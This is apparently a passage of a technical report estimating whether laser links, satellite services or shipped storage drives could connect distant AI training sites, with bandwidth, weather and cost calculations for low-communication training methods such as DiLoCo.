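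The Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a ground-to-ground test in December 2026 with a peak rate of 1 Tbit/s. The institute responsible set it up at its Miyun satellite station near Beijing to imitate a link from a satellite. According to Global Times, the link ran without errors for several hours in strong turbulence, at a transmission efficiency above 95%. The China Science Daily report *面向6G，国内激光通信最高速率无线实验验证完成* (高, 2026) describes the error-free period more loosely as "hour-scale". Xataka's *China acaba de transmitir datos a 125 GB por segundo* notes that the institute did not say how long it held the peak rate. Neither these three articles nor Xinhua's *China's satellite networks gain new high-speed communication solution* (2026) gives the distance between the terminals. The result is therefore good evidence that equipment can cope with turbulence for hours, but it does not show how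 far apart two stations could be.

Several European trials reached higher rates or longer distances. Most of the figures below come from NICT's own comparison with earlier work.

| Trial | Distance | Data rate | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aveiro, Portugal, 2023 | 1.8 km | 4 Tbit/s | field trial |
| Eindhoven, Netherlands, 2025 | 4.6 km | 5.7 Tbit/s | over the city center, 22 wavelengths |
| NICT, Tokyo, 2025 | 7.4 km | 2 Tbit/s | over a built-up area, 5 wavelengths |
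| German Aerospace Center, 2019 | 10.45 km | 13.16 Tbit/s | 54 wavelengths |
| ETH Zurich, 2023 | 53 km | 1 Tbit/s | across the Swiss Alps, one wavelength |
| Qinghai Lake, China, 2025 | 104.8 km | 0.112 Tbit/s | over the lake, one wavelength |

These rates are better evidence of what the air can carry than of what an operator could buy. According to NICT, the earlier terabit trials used racks of laboratory instruments, and researchers often decoded the data later from recordings.

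In the Eindhoven trial, Van Vliet and colleagues measured the 22 wavelengths one after another. They sent a real signal on the wavelength under test and its two neighbors and filled the others with shaped noise. They recorded 25 samples of 10 microseconds for each wavelength, so each total data rate comes from 5.5 milliseconds of signal. Three runs within 30 hours gave totals of 5.69, 5.69 and 5.65 Tbit/s, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But they regularly realigned the terminals between measurements, which a working link would have to do without interrupting the data.

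Even so, these rates make ordinary training feasible over short distances. At 2 Tbit/s, the 16-bit gradients of a trillion parameters take 8 seconds to send. The sites can start sending about a third of the way into a 10-second step, so the exchange would finish 1.3 seconds late and the chips would be busy 88% of the time. Two NICT-class links, one for each direction, could therefore replace 32 parallel E-band links across a distance of 7.4 km. Eight sites need 2.8 Tbit/s, which is about half the rate in Eindhoven.

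### Commercial links

Links in regular use are much slower. Taara, which began in Alphabet's research laboratory X, sells terminals for up to 20 Gbit/s. It reported in 2021 that a 4.8 km link across the Congo River, between Brazzaville and Kinshasa, had carried nearly 700 TB in 20 days with 99.9% availability. That averages 3.2 Gbit/s, close to the 4 Gbit/s of the reference case, but the average reflects customers' usage rather than the link's capacity. The availability figure is the company's own and corresponds to about half an hour of outage, but 20 days is too short to include a year's weather.

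Japanese industry has also tested longer ground links. UKTIN's *NEC achieves Japan's longest terrestrial wireless optical communication over 10 km* describes a link of just over 10 km and another of about 3 km between the ground and an observation deck on the Tokyo Skytree.

Faster commercial equipment has covered much longer distances between aircraft. According to *Стартап Aalyria передал 200 ТБ данных по лазерному каналу между самолётами* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the American company Aalyria transferred nearly 200 TB in about three hours between two aircraft 318 km apart over Colorado. The company gives an average rate of 60 to 80 Gbit/s, but 200 TB in three hours is about 148 Gbit/s, probably because the total counts both directions. At 60 Gbit/s, the 0.5 TB of the reference case would take a little over a minute. Aircraft at high altitude fly above fog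 and most clouds, so the test is little evidence of how often a link between two buildings would work.

### A fast link that works one percent of the time

A 400 Gbit/s link that works only 1% of the time carries 4 Gbit/s on average, the rate the 4-bit reference case requires. If only average throughput counted, weather would hardly matter for low-communication training. Satellite operators reason similarly about their own data. Huang Peng, who directs the Chinese ground station, told Xinhua that lasers suit services with very large amounts of data and fairly relaxed deadlines.

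The arithmetic is correct, but an average does not show how long the sites must wait between exchanges of updates. At 400 Gbit/s, one exchange takes 10 seconds. If the link works for 10 seconds in every 1,000, the sites can follow the normal schedule of 100 steps. If the same 1% comes as a quarter of an hour once a day, they can complete a normal exchange in the first 10 seconds, but most of the rest of that window is useless because they have little new to send.

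Suppose the sites train for at most 2,000 steps (5.6 hours) without an exchange, the longest interval in the published experiments, and then stop until the link returns. The same average rate then gives very different results:

| When the link works | Length of each gap | Steps that fit into the gap | Share of time the chips can train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds in every 1,000 | 16.5 minutes | 99 | 100% |
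| 36 seconds in every hour | 59 minutes | 356 | 100% |
| 14.4 minutes a day | 23.8 hours | about 8,550 | 24% |
| 3.65 days a year | 361 days | about 3.1 million | 1% |

The 2,000-step limit is approximate, and a trillion-parameter model might tolerate more or fewer steps. Even doubling the limit would not bring the links in the last two rows within it.

Weather statistics often give only the share of time that a link works. Universe Today's *Space Lasers Are Fast, But Clouds Still Rule the Forecast* reports estimates by the physicist Slava Turyshev for ground stations that receive lasers from space. One station is available a little over 60% of the time, and a pair in the American Southwest about 85%. If the clouds over the two stations were independent, the pair would reach about 84%, so the second station seems to be clear during most of the first one's outages. At 60% availability, a 400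 Gbit/s link would average 240 Gbit/s, 60 times what the reference case needs. But the availability would be the same whether the other 40% of the time was lost to passing clouds or to whole overcast weeks.

Cloud figures overstate the outages for a beam between two buildings, because the beam normally passes underneath the clouds. The main obstacle is fog, which can last far longer than any tested interval. In December 2006, fog disrupted flights at London's Heathrow Airport for about four days. Visibility varied, so a laser link might have had occasional openings, and at 400 Gbit/s a 10-second opening is enough for a full exchange once the terminals have realigned. In the worst case, the link would have been down for all four days, or about 34,600 steps.

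That would not ruin the training run, because the sites can pause. They would train for the first 5.6 hours and wait for the remaining 90, so a 100-day run would lose about 4% of its computing time. The share of time lost to pausing can never exceed the share of time the link is down. If a pair of sites had fog 2% of the time, it would lose at most 2% of its computing time on average, however the foggy hours were grouped.

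A real laser link between buildings thus works most of the time and has occasional long gaps, which is almost the reverse of the link in the 1% argument. In most climates, that is good enough for low-communication training, and also for ordinary training if the developer accepts a halt whenever fog arrives. An intermittent link is unsuitable where fog or low cloud is present for much of the year, such as on a mountain ridge that is often inside the clouds.

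### Covering 100 km

Light at 1,550 nm loses about 0.2 dB per kilometer in fiber, or 20 dB over 100 km. Operators usually place amplifiers 80 to 100 km apart, so two sites 100 km apart need at most one amplifier between them. In slight haze, the loss per kilometer in air is about twice that in glass, but fog, hills and the curve of the Earth are reasons to keep hops through the air short.

| Link over 100 km | Hops | Stations, including both ends |
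|---|---|---|
| Fiber | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Laser, hops as long as the ETH Zurich trial | 2 | 3 |
| Laser, hops as long as the German trial | 10 | 11 |
| Laser, hops as long as the NICT trial | 14 | 15 |
| Laser, hops as long as the Eindhoven trial | 22 | 23 |
| E-band radio, 5 to 10 km hops | 10 to 20 | 11 to 21 |

The link over Qinghai Lake would cover the distance in a single hop, and its 112 Gbit/s is 28 times the rate of the 4-bit reference case. Few places would allow such a link, because over 105 km the Earth's curve rises about 200 meters above a straight line between the ends. Both stations would have to be on high ground with nothing tall between them. Over 7.4 km the rise is about a meter, so a clear view between rooftops is enough.

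Shortening the hops cannot realistically keep a chain working in dense fog. With the 30 dB margin and 200 m visibility, a 100 km route would need about 280 hops under the Kim model and about 200 under the Kruse model. At 1 km visibility, hops of roughly 3 km would work, and the route would need 31 to 34 of them. An operator might therefore choose hops short enough to work in mist and accept that dense fog will interrupt the route.

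A chain of laser links fails when any one hop is in fog. If each of 14 hops is foggy 2% of the time, the route is down about 25% of the time when fog at each hop is independent, and 2% of the time when fog always covers the whole route at once. Real routes fall between the two, closer to 2% on a flat plain and closer to 25% where every river valley has its own fog.

Storage at the relay stations would reduce the losses. Each station could save an update on a drive and send it as soon as the next hop clears, so the hops would not all have to be clear at once. This adds little delay in good weather. Passing 0.5 TB through 14 hops in sequence at 400 Gbit/s takes 140 seconds, or 14 training steps. Fog could still delay an update for hours, and the gap between exchanges would then matter just as it does on a single hop.

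Power, roof access and maintenance for 13 relay stations would be modest expenses for a company with two large datacenters. The equipment is more uncertain. Commercial terminals, at 20 Gbit/s each, could already meet the 4-bit requirement and, if outages are rare, the 16 Gbit/s that 16-bit updates need. A terabit chain would require terminals like NICT's at every station, but published trials have tested only single hops.

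### A radio for the foggy days

Many of these gaps would disappear if the operator put an E-band radio next to each laser. Fog droplets are tiny compared with the 3.7 mm waves of an 80 GHz radio, so fog with a visibility of 300 m weakens the radio signal by only a few tenths of a decibel per kilometer. The same fog weakens a laser beam by 57 dB per kilometer, according to the Kim model.

Rain weakens both the laser and the radio. At 32 mm/h, the 80 GHz radio loses 13.8 dB per kilometer, and a common formula for lasers (1.076 × R^0.67, with R in millimeters per hour) gives a loss of about 11 dB per kilometer. A cloudburst can therefore interrupt both links at once. But rain usually stops a 5 km radio hop for only a few minutes, so the sites can wait out those interruptions and use the radio during the longer laser outages caused by fog.

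A laser with 95% availability and a radio with 99.5% would both be down only 0.025% of the time, about two hours a year, if they failed independently. Some storms affect both, so the true figure would be higher. Global Times reports that Huang wants to combine the two for satellites for similar reasons, using microwaves for urgent data in any weather and lasers for large amounts of data that can wait.

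For the reference case, the radio alone provides enough capacity, at 4 to 20 Gbit/s. The laser helps when the sites need more. A restarted site that has to copy 6 TB of weights and optimizer data would wait 40 minutes at 20 Gbit/s but 2 minutes at 400 Gbit/s. With terabit lasers, two sites could use ordinary training in clear weather and exchange updates by radio every 100 steps in fog. It is unclear how well a model would train through repeated switches between the two methods, since they use different optimizers. The radio would at least keep both sites working.

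## Satellite links

A satellite link can cross an ocean because it needs ground equipment only at the two sites, whereas a chain of radio or laser relays needs a tower or rooftop every few kilometers. Two sites that exchange 4-bit updates every 1,000 seconds need 4 Gbit/s in each direction, and SpaceX already sells faster satellite connections to remote towns. A household satellite dish is nearly 200 times too slow, mainly because its upload speed is much lower than its download speed.

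### The path through space

A terminal (an antenna with its radio equipment) at the first site sends the data up to a satellite. If the second site is also within the satellite's range, the satellite sends the data straight down to it. A satellite at 550 km can serve terminals up to roughly 1,000 km away, so sites more than about 2,000 km apart need at least two satellites. Many newer satellites pass data to each other by laser until the data reaches one above the destination.

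A satellite internet customer's data usually comes down at one of the operator's own ground stations and continues by cable. Two sites with ordinary satellite internet might therefore exchange updates partly over the operator's fiber, even if no cable joined them directly.

The slowest part of the path sets the speed:

data rate from A to B = the lowest of A's upload rate, the satellites' rate and B's download rate

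The slowest part of a satellite link is usually the upload, because most customers receive far more than they send and operators build their networks to match. Training sites send as much as they receive, so they can't use the spare download capacity. The lasers between satellites rarely limit the speed. Converge Digest's *Starlink V3 Boosts Per-Satellite Downlink Capacity to 1 Tbps* (2026) reports that each of SpaceX's newest satellites has six lasers at 400 Gbit/s each, so 4 Gbit/s of traffic would fill 1% of one laser link.

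### Household terminals

SpaceX's Starlink is the largest satellite network, with more than 11,000 satellites in low orbit. Mediasat's *Starlink’s U.S. Download Speeds Near 120 Mbps* (2026) reports speed tests by the research company Ookla from the first half of 2026, in which Starlink's median speeds in the United States were 119.71 Mbit/s for downloads and 20.73 Mbit/s for uploads. Upload speeds had risen 42% within a year.

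At these rates, one terminal would take about 9 hours to receive the reference case's 0.5 TB payload and 54 hours to send it. Each site would need 34 terminals to receive 4 Gbit/s and 193 to send it.

A business customer with a well-placed dish may do better than the median, because home Wi-Fi slows some of the tests and one popular plan caps downloads at about 100 Mbit/s. But a speed test lasts only seconds. 193 terminals uploading day and night from one address would load the network far more than 193 households do, and might not all reach the median rate.

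### What one area has to share

Starlink divides the ground into cells about 20 km across and points radio beams at each. *Toward Pseudorange-Based PNT with Starlink* (2026) puts the maximum at 128 download beams per cell, with eight beams for each combination of eight frequency channels and two polarizations. *Timing Properties of the Starlink Ku-Band Downlink* (2025) gave a maximum of 16. When more satellites are in view, more of them can serve the same cell on the same frequencies from different directions.

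SpaceX's figures for its satellites allow a rough estimate of what a cell can carry. Its new V3 model can send 1 Tbit/s down to customers and receive 160 Gbit/s from them, which the company describes as about 10 times the V2's downlink capacity and 22 times its uplink capacity. That puts the V2 at about 100 Gbit/s down and 7.3 Gbit/s up. Dividing a satellite's capacity by its number of beams gives an average per beam, and multiplying that by 128 gives the most a cell could carry.

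| | V2 download | V2 upload | V3 download | V3 upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite | 100 Gbit/s | 7.3 Gbit/s | 1,000 Gbit/s | 160 Gbit/s |
| Beams per satellite | 192 | 144 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Average per beam | 0.52 Gbit/s | 0.05 Gbit/s | 0.49 Gbit/s | 0.08 Gbit/s |
| Cell with 128 beams | 67 Gbit/s | 6.5 Gbit/s | 63 Gbit/s | 10 Gbit/s |

The upload figures are less certain than the download figures, because the maximum of 128 applies to download beams and uploads may have a different limit. Sources also count beams differently. *SkyShare* (2026), a study of how satellites and radio telescopes can share the sky, lists 80 download beams for the V2 Mini satellite. At that count, a cell could receive about 160 Gbit/s.

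By this estimate, a site that sent 4 Gbit/s through household terminals would use about 60% of its cell's upload capacity, which it would share with everyone else within 20 km. Sending 16 Gbit/s would take two and a half times the cell's capacity. The operator could spread the terminals over neighboring cells and collect the data by short radio hops, but would then have to build a ground network as well. At 0.2 Gbit/s, the rate that 146-fold compression might allow, ten terminals would be enough and would use about 3% of the cell's capacity.

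The speed tests suggest that such sharing already slows customers down. Texas, Florida and Washington are among the five states with the most tests and among the ten with the lowest speeds.

V3 satellites may help a single site less than their total capacity suggests. They have more than ten times as many beams as V2 satellites, but the average beam carries about the same download traffic and only about 50% more upload traffic. Most of the new capacity therefore comes from serving more places at once. SpaceX says the satellites can shift capacity toward busy areas, so a large customer might get more than the average.

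The first 26 V3 satellites reached orbit on 28 September 2026, and SpaceX expected them to start serving customers within weeks, according to TelecomTV's *SpaceX deploys V3 Starlink satellites as Starship reaches orbit*. SpaceX president Gwynne Shotwell has said customers will notice the difference once a few hundred are in orbit, possibly by mid-2027. In its 2025 *Network Update*, Starlink promised more than 200 Gbit/s of upload capacity per satellite, a quarter more than the current figure.

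SpaceX's longer-term plans are much less certain. *Маск обещает увеличить пропускную способность Starlink в 100 раз за три года* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports chief executive Elon Musk's forecast that Starlink's capacity will grow from 800 Tbit/s to 80,000 Tbit/s within two or three years. The present figure is plausible, at about 73 Gbit/s for each of 11,000 satellites. The forecast requires ten times as many satellites. According to *Wow! Watch SpaceX's Starship megarocket deploy satellites into orbit for 1st time*, a planned network of 100,000 would take nearly 1,700 launches of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Starship, which first reached orbit that September, would have to launch about eleven times a week to complete the network in three years.

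### Gateways

SpaceX also sells a much faster connection, the community gateway, to local internet providers. It uses larger antennas than household terminals and separate frequencies in the Ka band, so it does not compete with them for beams. Starlink says its first gateway, on the Alaskan island of Unalaska, can carry 10 Gbit/s in each direction and works more than 99% of the time. The reseller Speedcast's page *Starlink Community Gateway* advertises a newer version, the bonded gateway, with up to 20 Gbit/s in each direction and frequencies that no other customer uses.

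One community gateway could therefore carry the 4-bit updates of the reference case using less than half its capacity. One bonded gateway could carry 16-bit updates, which need 16 Gbit/s. Downtime of 1% and a delay of under 90 milliseconds would matter little on this schedule. The larger capacity would also help after a failure, because a restarted site could copy its 6 TB of weights and optimizer data in 80 minutes at 10 Gbit/s.

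In July 2024 a Starlink executive posted a speed test of a gateway at sea, which received at 8.1 Gbit/s but sent at only 2.8 Gbit/s, according to Telecompetitor's *Starlink Speeds Hits 8.2 Gbps Download in Test*. At those rates, a site could receive the 0.5 TB payload in a little over 8 minutes but would need 24 minutes to send it. That is longer than the interval between exchanges, so the gateway would have been too slow for 4-bit updates every 100 steps. Musk said at the time that uploads would soon exceed 8 Gbit/s. The operator and a reseller now advertise equal upload and download rates, but a developer would want to measure the sustained upload rate before relying on them.

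Two local companies installed bonded gateways in Utqiagvik, Alaska, the northernmost city in the United States, in June 2026. The equipment keeps the city connected when its main network fails, according to Quintillion's *OptimERA xG Deploys Starlink in Utqiagvik, Alaska* (2026), and adds 20 Gbps of capacity, according to Converge Digest's *Starlink Bonded Gateways Add 20 Gbps to Quintillion Network in Arctic* (2026). The telephone company GCI has also agreed to use bonded gateways in larger Alaskan communities such as Bethel and Sitka. The lasers between satellites allow such service far from any Starlink ground station, according to Broadband Breakfast's *GCI Partners With Starlink to Bring Connectivity to Alaska* (2026). These gateways connect customers to the internet. Two AI sites could use the same hardware to connect to each other, but SpaceX would have to agree to route the data between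 their gateways without sending it through a ground station and fiber.

Starlink lists community gateways from $75,000 per month for each Gbit/s, plus $1.25 million upfront. Two sites at 4 Gbit/s each would cost $600,000 a month and $2.5 million upfront, or about $4.5 million for a 100-day training run. At 16 Gbit/s each, with two gateways per site, the same run would cost about $13 million. Both are small sums for a company with two large datacenters.

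### Amazon and Blue Origin

Amazon is building a rival network, Leo, formerly Project Kuiper. Broadband Breakfast's *Bezos’s Blue Origin Planning Satellite Broadband Service for Enterprise Customers* (2026) reports a target of 1 Gbit/s for Leo's business customers, but only for downloads. Even if uploads were as fast, a site would need four terminals to send 4 Gbit/s.

The network is also late. American regulators required Amazon to have 1,618 satellites in orbit by July 2026, but IEEE ComSoc (2026) reported in May that it had launched only about 240 and had asked for two more years. The company seems to be short of rockets rather than satellites, since *Amazon Hits 1,000 Sat Milestone; Blue Origin Bolsters Sat Manufacturing* (Jewett, 2026) reported in October that it had built 1,000 satellites.

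Blue Origin, the rocket company of Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, has announced TeraWave, a separate network for large customers. It would have 5,408 satellites, 5,280 of them in low orbit. Blue Origin promises each customer up to 144 Gbit/s by radio in both directions and intends to start launching in the last quarter of 2027. In its application to the regulator, the company cites AI workloads and traffic between datacenters as reasons for the network (Via Satellite, 2026). TeraWave would also offer the direct point-to-point connections that training sites need.

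At 144 Gbit/s, one TeraWave connection would carry nine times what the reference case needs for 16-bit updates. The company expects to serve at most about 100,000 customers. If all of them used 144 Gbit/s at once, each low-orbit satellite would have to carry 2.7 Tbit/s, even if no satellite were ever idle over empty ocean. That is well above the capacity of a Starlink V3, so customers would presumably have to share capacity, and the rate at a busy location could be much lower.

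### Higher orbits

A geostationary satellite stays above the same point on the equator, so a site can use a fixed dish. Viasat lists a capacity of more than 1 Tbit/s for each of two satellites that entered service in 2026, one for the Americas and one for Asia and the Pacific. Two sites that each send 4 Gbit/s would use less than 1% of one satellite's capacity, and at 16 Gbit/s each they would use about 3%.

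A single site could get only part of that total, though, because the satellite spreads its capacity over many beams and two continents, and a site can use only the beams that reach it. Viasat's network also carries mostly downloads, like other networks for households and aircraft. A developer would probably have to negotiate for several beams' worth of upload capacity in one place, but the quarter-second delay would not be an obstacle.

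The satellite operator SES runs the O3b mPOWER network in medium orbit, between the low and geostationary orbits. ABI Research's *SDA and Mega Constellations Ignite Optical Communications Terminals Market* gives 10 Gbit/s for the network's fastest business service. If customers can send as well as receive at that rate, one connection per site would carry 4-bit updates and two would carry 16-bit ones. A developer could also divide the traffic among SES, Viasat and SpaceX if one company could not supply enough capacity.

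### Lasers between satellites and the ground

In January 2026 the Chinese satellite AIRSAT-02 sent data to the ground by laser at 120 Gbit/s. Antena 3, relaying a Xinhua report, said that the longest continuous contact lasted 108 seconds and that the satellite delivered 12.656 terabits. That is about 1.6 TB, or three 4-bit payloads of the reference case. The link must have run at nearly full speed throughout, because 108 seconds at 120 Gbit/s would deliver 12.96 terabits. The satellite and the station connected within seconds, with a success rate above 93%.

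The engineers had reached 10 Gbit/s in 2023 and 60 Gbit/s in 2025, and they doubled the 2025 rate by changing only the satellite's software. The ground station, on the Pamir Plateau in western China, has a telescope half a meter wide. DonanımHaber describes it as China's first such station in routine commercial operation.

The result is a national record. NASA's TBIRD, an experimental laser terminal on a small satellite, had already reached 200 Gbit/s in 2023. Both satellites sent data only from orbit to the ground. This suits a satellite that photographs the Earth, but training sites would also have to send updates up to the satellite at a similar rate.

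Sending data up by laser is harder than sending it down. The turbulent air lies near the ground, so it deflects a rising beam at the start of its path, and a deflection of ten millionths of a radian moves the beam by about 6 meters over 600 km. A beam from space meets that air at the end of its path, where a slight deflection makes little difference. Ground stations can also have larger telescopes and mirrors that correct for the distortion, as Optics & Photonics News' *Lift Off for Space Lasers* explains, whereas a satellite has little room for either.

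If engineers solved this and a satellite could also receive 120 Gbit/s, it could collect an update from one site, store it, and deliver it when it passed over the other. Sending a 4-bit payload takes 33 seconds, so a 108-second contact would be long enough to upload one update and download another. A 16-bit payload of 2 TB would not fit into one contact.

The number of contacts depends more on the schedule than on the amount of data. At an average of 4 Gbit/s, each site has to send 346 terabits a day, which would fit into 28 contacts like the one in January. But an exchange every 1,000 seconds takes 86 contacts a day, because each contact can carry only the updates that exist at the time. If the sites trained for nearly 2,000 steps between exchanges, the longest interval in the published experiments, five contacts a day would be enough. These would have to be about five hours apart, and clouds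 would block some of them. A single satellite in low orbit usually passes over a site several times in a row and then not for many hours, so even this schedule would need several satellites.

Two companies plan to avoid such gaps with lasers from medium orbit, where a satellite stays in view for hours. TeraWave's other 128 satellites would provide up to 6 Tbit/s to large customers. Musk responded that SpaceX would eventually exceed that with its own lasers.

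Endeavor Optical Networks (EON), a startup, plans to use fewer satellites. According to Payload's *Endeavor Optical Networks Emerges from Stealth*, about 20 would orbit at 13,000 km. Each would redirect a laser beam from one ground station to another, with a target capacity of 2.4 Tbit/s per link. The company mainly wants to replace undersea cables, but the Center for Freeform Optics, a research center it has joined, lists AI laboratories among EON's potential customers.

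At 2.4 Tbit/s in each direction, an EON link would be just fast enough for ordinary training between two sites. Sending the 16-bit gradients of a trillion parameters would take 6.7 seconds. If a site started sending a third of the way into a 10-second step, it would finish just as the step ended, and the trip through space would add about a tenth of a second. As long as both ground stations had clear sky, the chips would be busy 99% of the time. With eight sites, each would need 2.8 Tbit/s, slightly more than one link provides.

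EON has no working link yet. It has raised $10.8 million and plans a demonstration in low orbit for late 2027 or early 2028. That will test the components, but the company will still have to prove that the link works over the full distance to medium orbit. It aims to be fully operational by 2029. To cope with clouds, it plans several ground stations in each region, which would pass data to nearby customers, presumably by fiber. A cap on fiber links to AI datacenters could therefore still affect part of the route.

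### How many connections two sites need

The number of connections follows from dividing the required rate by the upload rate of one connection and rounding up. Each of the two sites would need this many:

| Connection | Status in late 2026 | Upload rate | For 0.2 Gbit/s | For 4 Gbit/s | For 16 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink household terminal | in service | 0.021 Gbit/s | 10 | 193 | 772 |
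| Amazon Leo business terminal | planned | 1 Gbit/s, if uploads match downloads | 1 | 4 | 16 |
| Starlink community gateway | in service | 10 Gbit/s | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Starlink bonded gateway | in service | 20 Gbit/s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SES medium-orbit service | in service | 10 Gbit/s, if symmetrical | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| TeraWave radio | announced, launches from late 2027 | 144 Gbit/s | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| EON laser | announced for 2029 | 2,400 Gbit/s | 1 | 1 | 1 |

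Community gateways are the practical choice today. Household terminals make sense only if the compression reported for Covenant-72B also works at a trillion parameters. With eight sites, each site would have to send 7 Gbit/s for 4-bit updates, which fits into one community gateway. For 16-bit updates, each would have to send 28 Gbit/s, which takes two bonded gateways.

Ordinary training needs far more capacity than the satellite services now on sale provide. At 1.6 Tbit/s, each site would need 80 bonded gateways, which would cost two sites $240 million a month at the list price for community gateways. In less than two months, the bill would reach the $410 million that Epoch AI estimates for the fiber and switches of its ten-gigawatt network, which has nearly 4,000 times the capacity.

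Starlink's household frequencies could not carry ordinary training either. If about 3% of the satellites are over the United States at any moment, and each is as capable as a V2, they can receive a total of about 2.4 Tbit/s from customers across the country. Two training sites would have to send 3.2 Tbit/s.

Reinforcement learning suits satellites much better, because sites that only generate attempts receive far more data than they send. Receiving new 16-bit weights at 16 Gbit/s would take 134 household terminals at the median download rate, while two terminals could send back the text generated at a million tokens per second. By the estimate for a cell with 128 beams, such a site would use about a quarter of the local download capacity and less than 1% of the upload capacity. The training site, which sends out the weights, would still need a gateway.

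## Physical shipment of storage media

Two AI sites can also exchange updates by writing them to storage drives and sending the drives by van or aircraft. One drive can hold hundreds of updates, so the limit is travel time, which is hours, whereas a geostationary satellite adds only a quarter of a second. With one exchange a day, each site would take 8,640 ten-second training steps between exchanges, more than four times the longest interval in the published DiLoCo experiments. Researchers have merged models that were trained separately for longer, but the result differs from a jointly trained model.

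### The average rate of a shipment

The average rate of a shipment depends on the whole cycle, not just the time on the road:

average rate = data carried / (writing + travel + reading + merging + return)

If two sites send each other drives at the same time, each can merge the updates itself without waiting for a return journey. Eight sites doing the same would need 56 deliveries per exchange. Seven of them could instead send their updates to the eighth, which would merge them with its own and send back the result. That takes only 14 deliveries, but each exchange then requires two consecutive journeys.

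A shipment of 2 TB every 24 hours, which is one 16-bit payload of the reference case, averages 0.19 Gbit/s. A shipment of 1 PB (1,000 TB) every 24 hours averages 93 Gbit/s, nearly six times what the reference case needs for 16-bit updates every 1,000 seconds. But the larger shipment would not improve synchronization, because each site has only one new update to send per cycle. The other 998 TB would have to be something else, such as training data.

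Sending couriers more often than once per cycle would increase the average data rate but would not shorten the delay. If a courier left every 1,000 seconds, the drives would carry every update of the normal schedule, but each update would be 4,320 steps old after a 12-hour trip. Google DeepMind tested fragments up to 20 steps late.

### Capacity and speed of the drives

The largest drives on sale in 2026 are solid-state drives (SSDs), which store data on memory chips. Micron began shipping a 245.76 TB model, the 6600 ION, on May 5, 2026, according to StorageReview. In an announcement reposted by NikKTech (2026), Micron calls it the highest-capacity SSD on the market. Kioxia's LC9 has the same capacity, and Kioxia lists smaller versions starting at 30.72 TB.

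These drives are slow to write for their size. StorageReview's *Micron 6600 ION 245TB SSD Review* measured 2.84 GB per second when writing large blocks in sequence. For the LC9, StorageReview's *245TB KIOXIA LC9 SSD Sets New SSD Density Record* gives up to 3 GB per second for writing and 12 GB per second for reading. At Micron's measured write speed and Kioxia's maximum read speed, one drive would take this long:

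| Data | Time to write | Time to read |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit payload, 0.5 TB | 3 minutes | 42 seconds |
| 16-bit payload, 2 TB | 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Full copy for a restarted site, 6 TB | 35 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Full drive, 245.76 TB | 24 hours | 5.7 hours |

Five drives can hold a petabyte, but writing it to all five in parallel would take almost 20 hours and reading it almost five, which leaves no time for travel in a 24-hour cycle. Spreading the data across 50 drives would cut writing to two hours and reading to half an hour. An operator could also choose faster drives with less capacity, such as Micron's 6550 ION, which wrote more than 10 GB per second in the same test.

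None of this matters much in the reference case. A 4-bit payload fills 0.2% of the largest drive, so the sites have no reason to compress their updates. Each could send its weights and the optimizer's two running averages at 32 bits per number, a total of 12 TB. That fills 5% of one drive and takes 70 minutes to write, or less if the operator spreads it over several drives. Merging is simple arithmetic on each weight and should take minutes at most.

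### How the journey sets the schedule

Travel therefore takes up most of the cycle. The journey times below are assumptions that include loading, driving and connecting the drives at the destination.

| Journey | Cycle | Ten-second steps per cycle | Exchanges in 90 days | Average rate with 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van, 100 km | 2 hours | 720 | 1,080 | 2.2 Gbit/s |
| Van, 350 km | 5.5 hours | 1,980 | about 390 | 0.8 Gbit/s |
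| Aircraft, door to door | 24 hours | 8,640 | 90 | 0.19 Gbit/s |
| Aircraft, with two days' delay at a border | 72 hours | 25,920 | 30 | 0.06 Gbit/s |

Distance matters far more for shipped storage than for the other media. A van trip between sites 100 km apart would keep the interval well within the range researchers have tested, and a 350 km trip would keep it just within that range, but an overnight flight would put it far outside.

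While the drives are in transit, the sites can either wait or keep training. If they train for 2,000 steps (5.6 hours) and then wait for the delivery, their chips would be busy 74% of the time with the two-hour van journey, but only 19% with a 24-hour journey. If they keep training and use eager updates instead, each update arrives a full cycle late. A developer who used the van could then expect a slightly worse model, as in Kale and colleagues' test with 500 steps. Relying on daily flights would mean using an untested interval as well as updates that are a day out of date.

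### One exchange a day

A 90-day run with 10-second steps has about 778,000 steps, so daily shipments would allow 90 exchanges, one every 8,640 steps. DiLoCo has been tested with fewer exchanges, but nobody seems to have tested it with so many steps between them. In the original experiments, Douillard and colleagues trained their model for 24,000 steps in the ordinary way and then for 64,000 steps on separate workers. At the longest interval they used, 2,000 steps, the workers exchanged updates only 32 times.

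More recent work has mostly used shorter intervals. *LoRDO* (2026), which saves bandwidth by compressing the optimizer's matrices to a low rank, uses intervals of up to 1,024 steps. It reports that long intervals hurt strongly compressed versions most and could keep them from converging, but hardly affected lightly compressed ones. This is mildly encouraging for shipments, since drives have room for uncompressed updates.

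*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports losses for eight workers exchanging updates at four different intervals. With ordinary DiLoCo, the loss was 2.950 at 30 steps, 2.957 at 60, 2.976 at 120 and 3.008 at 240, so each doubling raised the loss by more than the one before. If every further doubling added only as much as the last one, the loss at 8,640 steps would be about 3.17, or 7.6% higher than at 30. That is a crude extrapolation. The paper's other eight-worker tests used a model with 178 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model could behave differently. The paper's own method, IsoLoCo, replaces DiLoCo's plain averaging with a technique from model merging. It had a lower loss at all four intervals, but workers must still exchange updates.

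Charles and colleagues disagree with Koneputugodage and colleagues about how model size affects tolerance for long intervals between exchanges, so it is unclear whether larger models would do better or worse. In one of Koneputugodage's comparisons, DiLoCo's perplexity after 10 billion tokens rose from 18.65 with 100 steps between exchanges to 22.67 with 500 and 28.17 with 1,000. If a trillion-parameter model's perplexity rose as sharply, daily shipments would be useless.

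A developer might get more out of the 90 exchanges by spacing them unevenly. *AutoLoCo* (2026) keeps DiLoCo's procedure but lets the interval and the outer optimizer's settings change during training. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning* that communication late in training improved the final model more than the same amount earlier. However, the time needed to ship drives sets a minimum interval, so a developer could skip early exchanges but could not make late ones more frequent.

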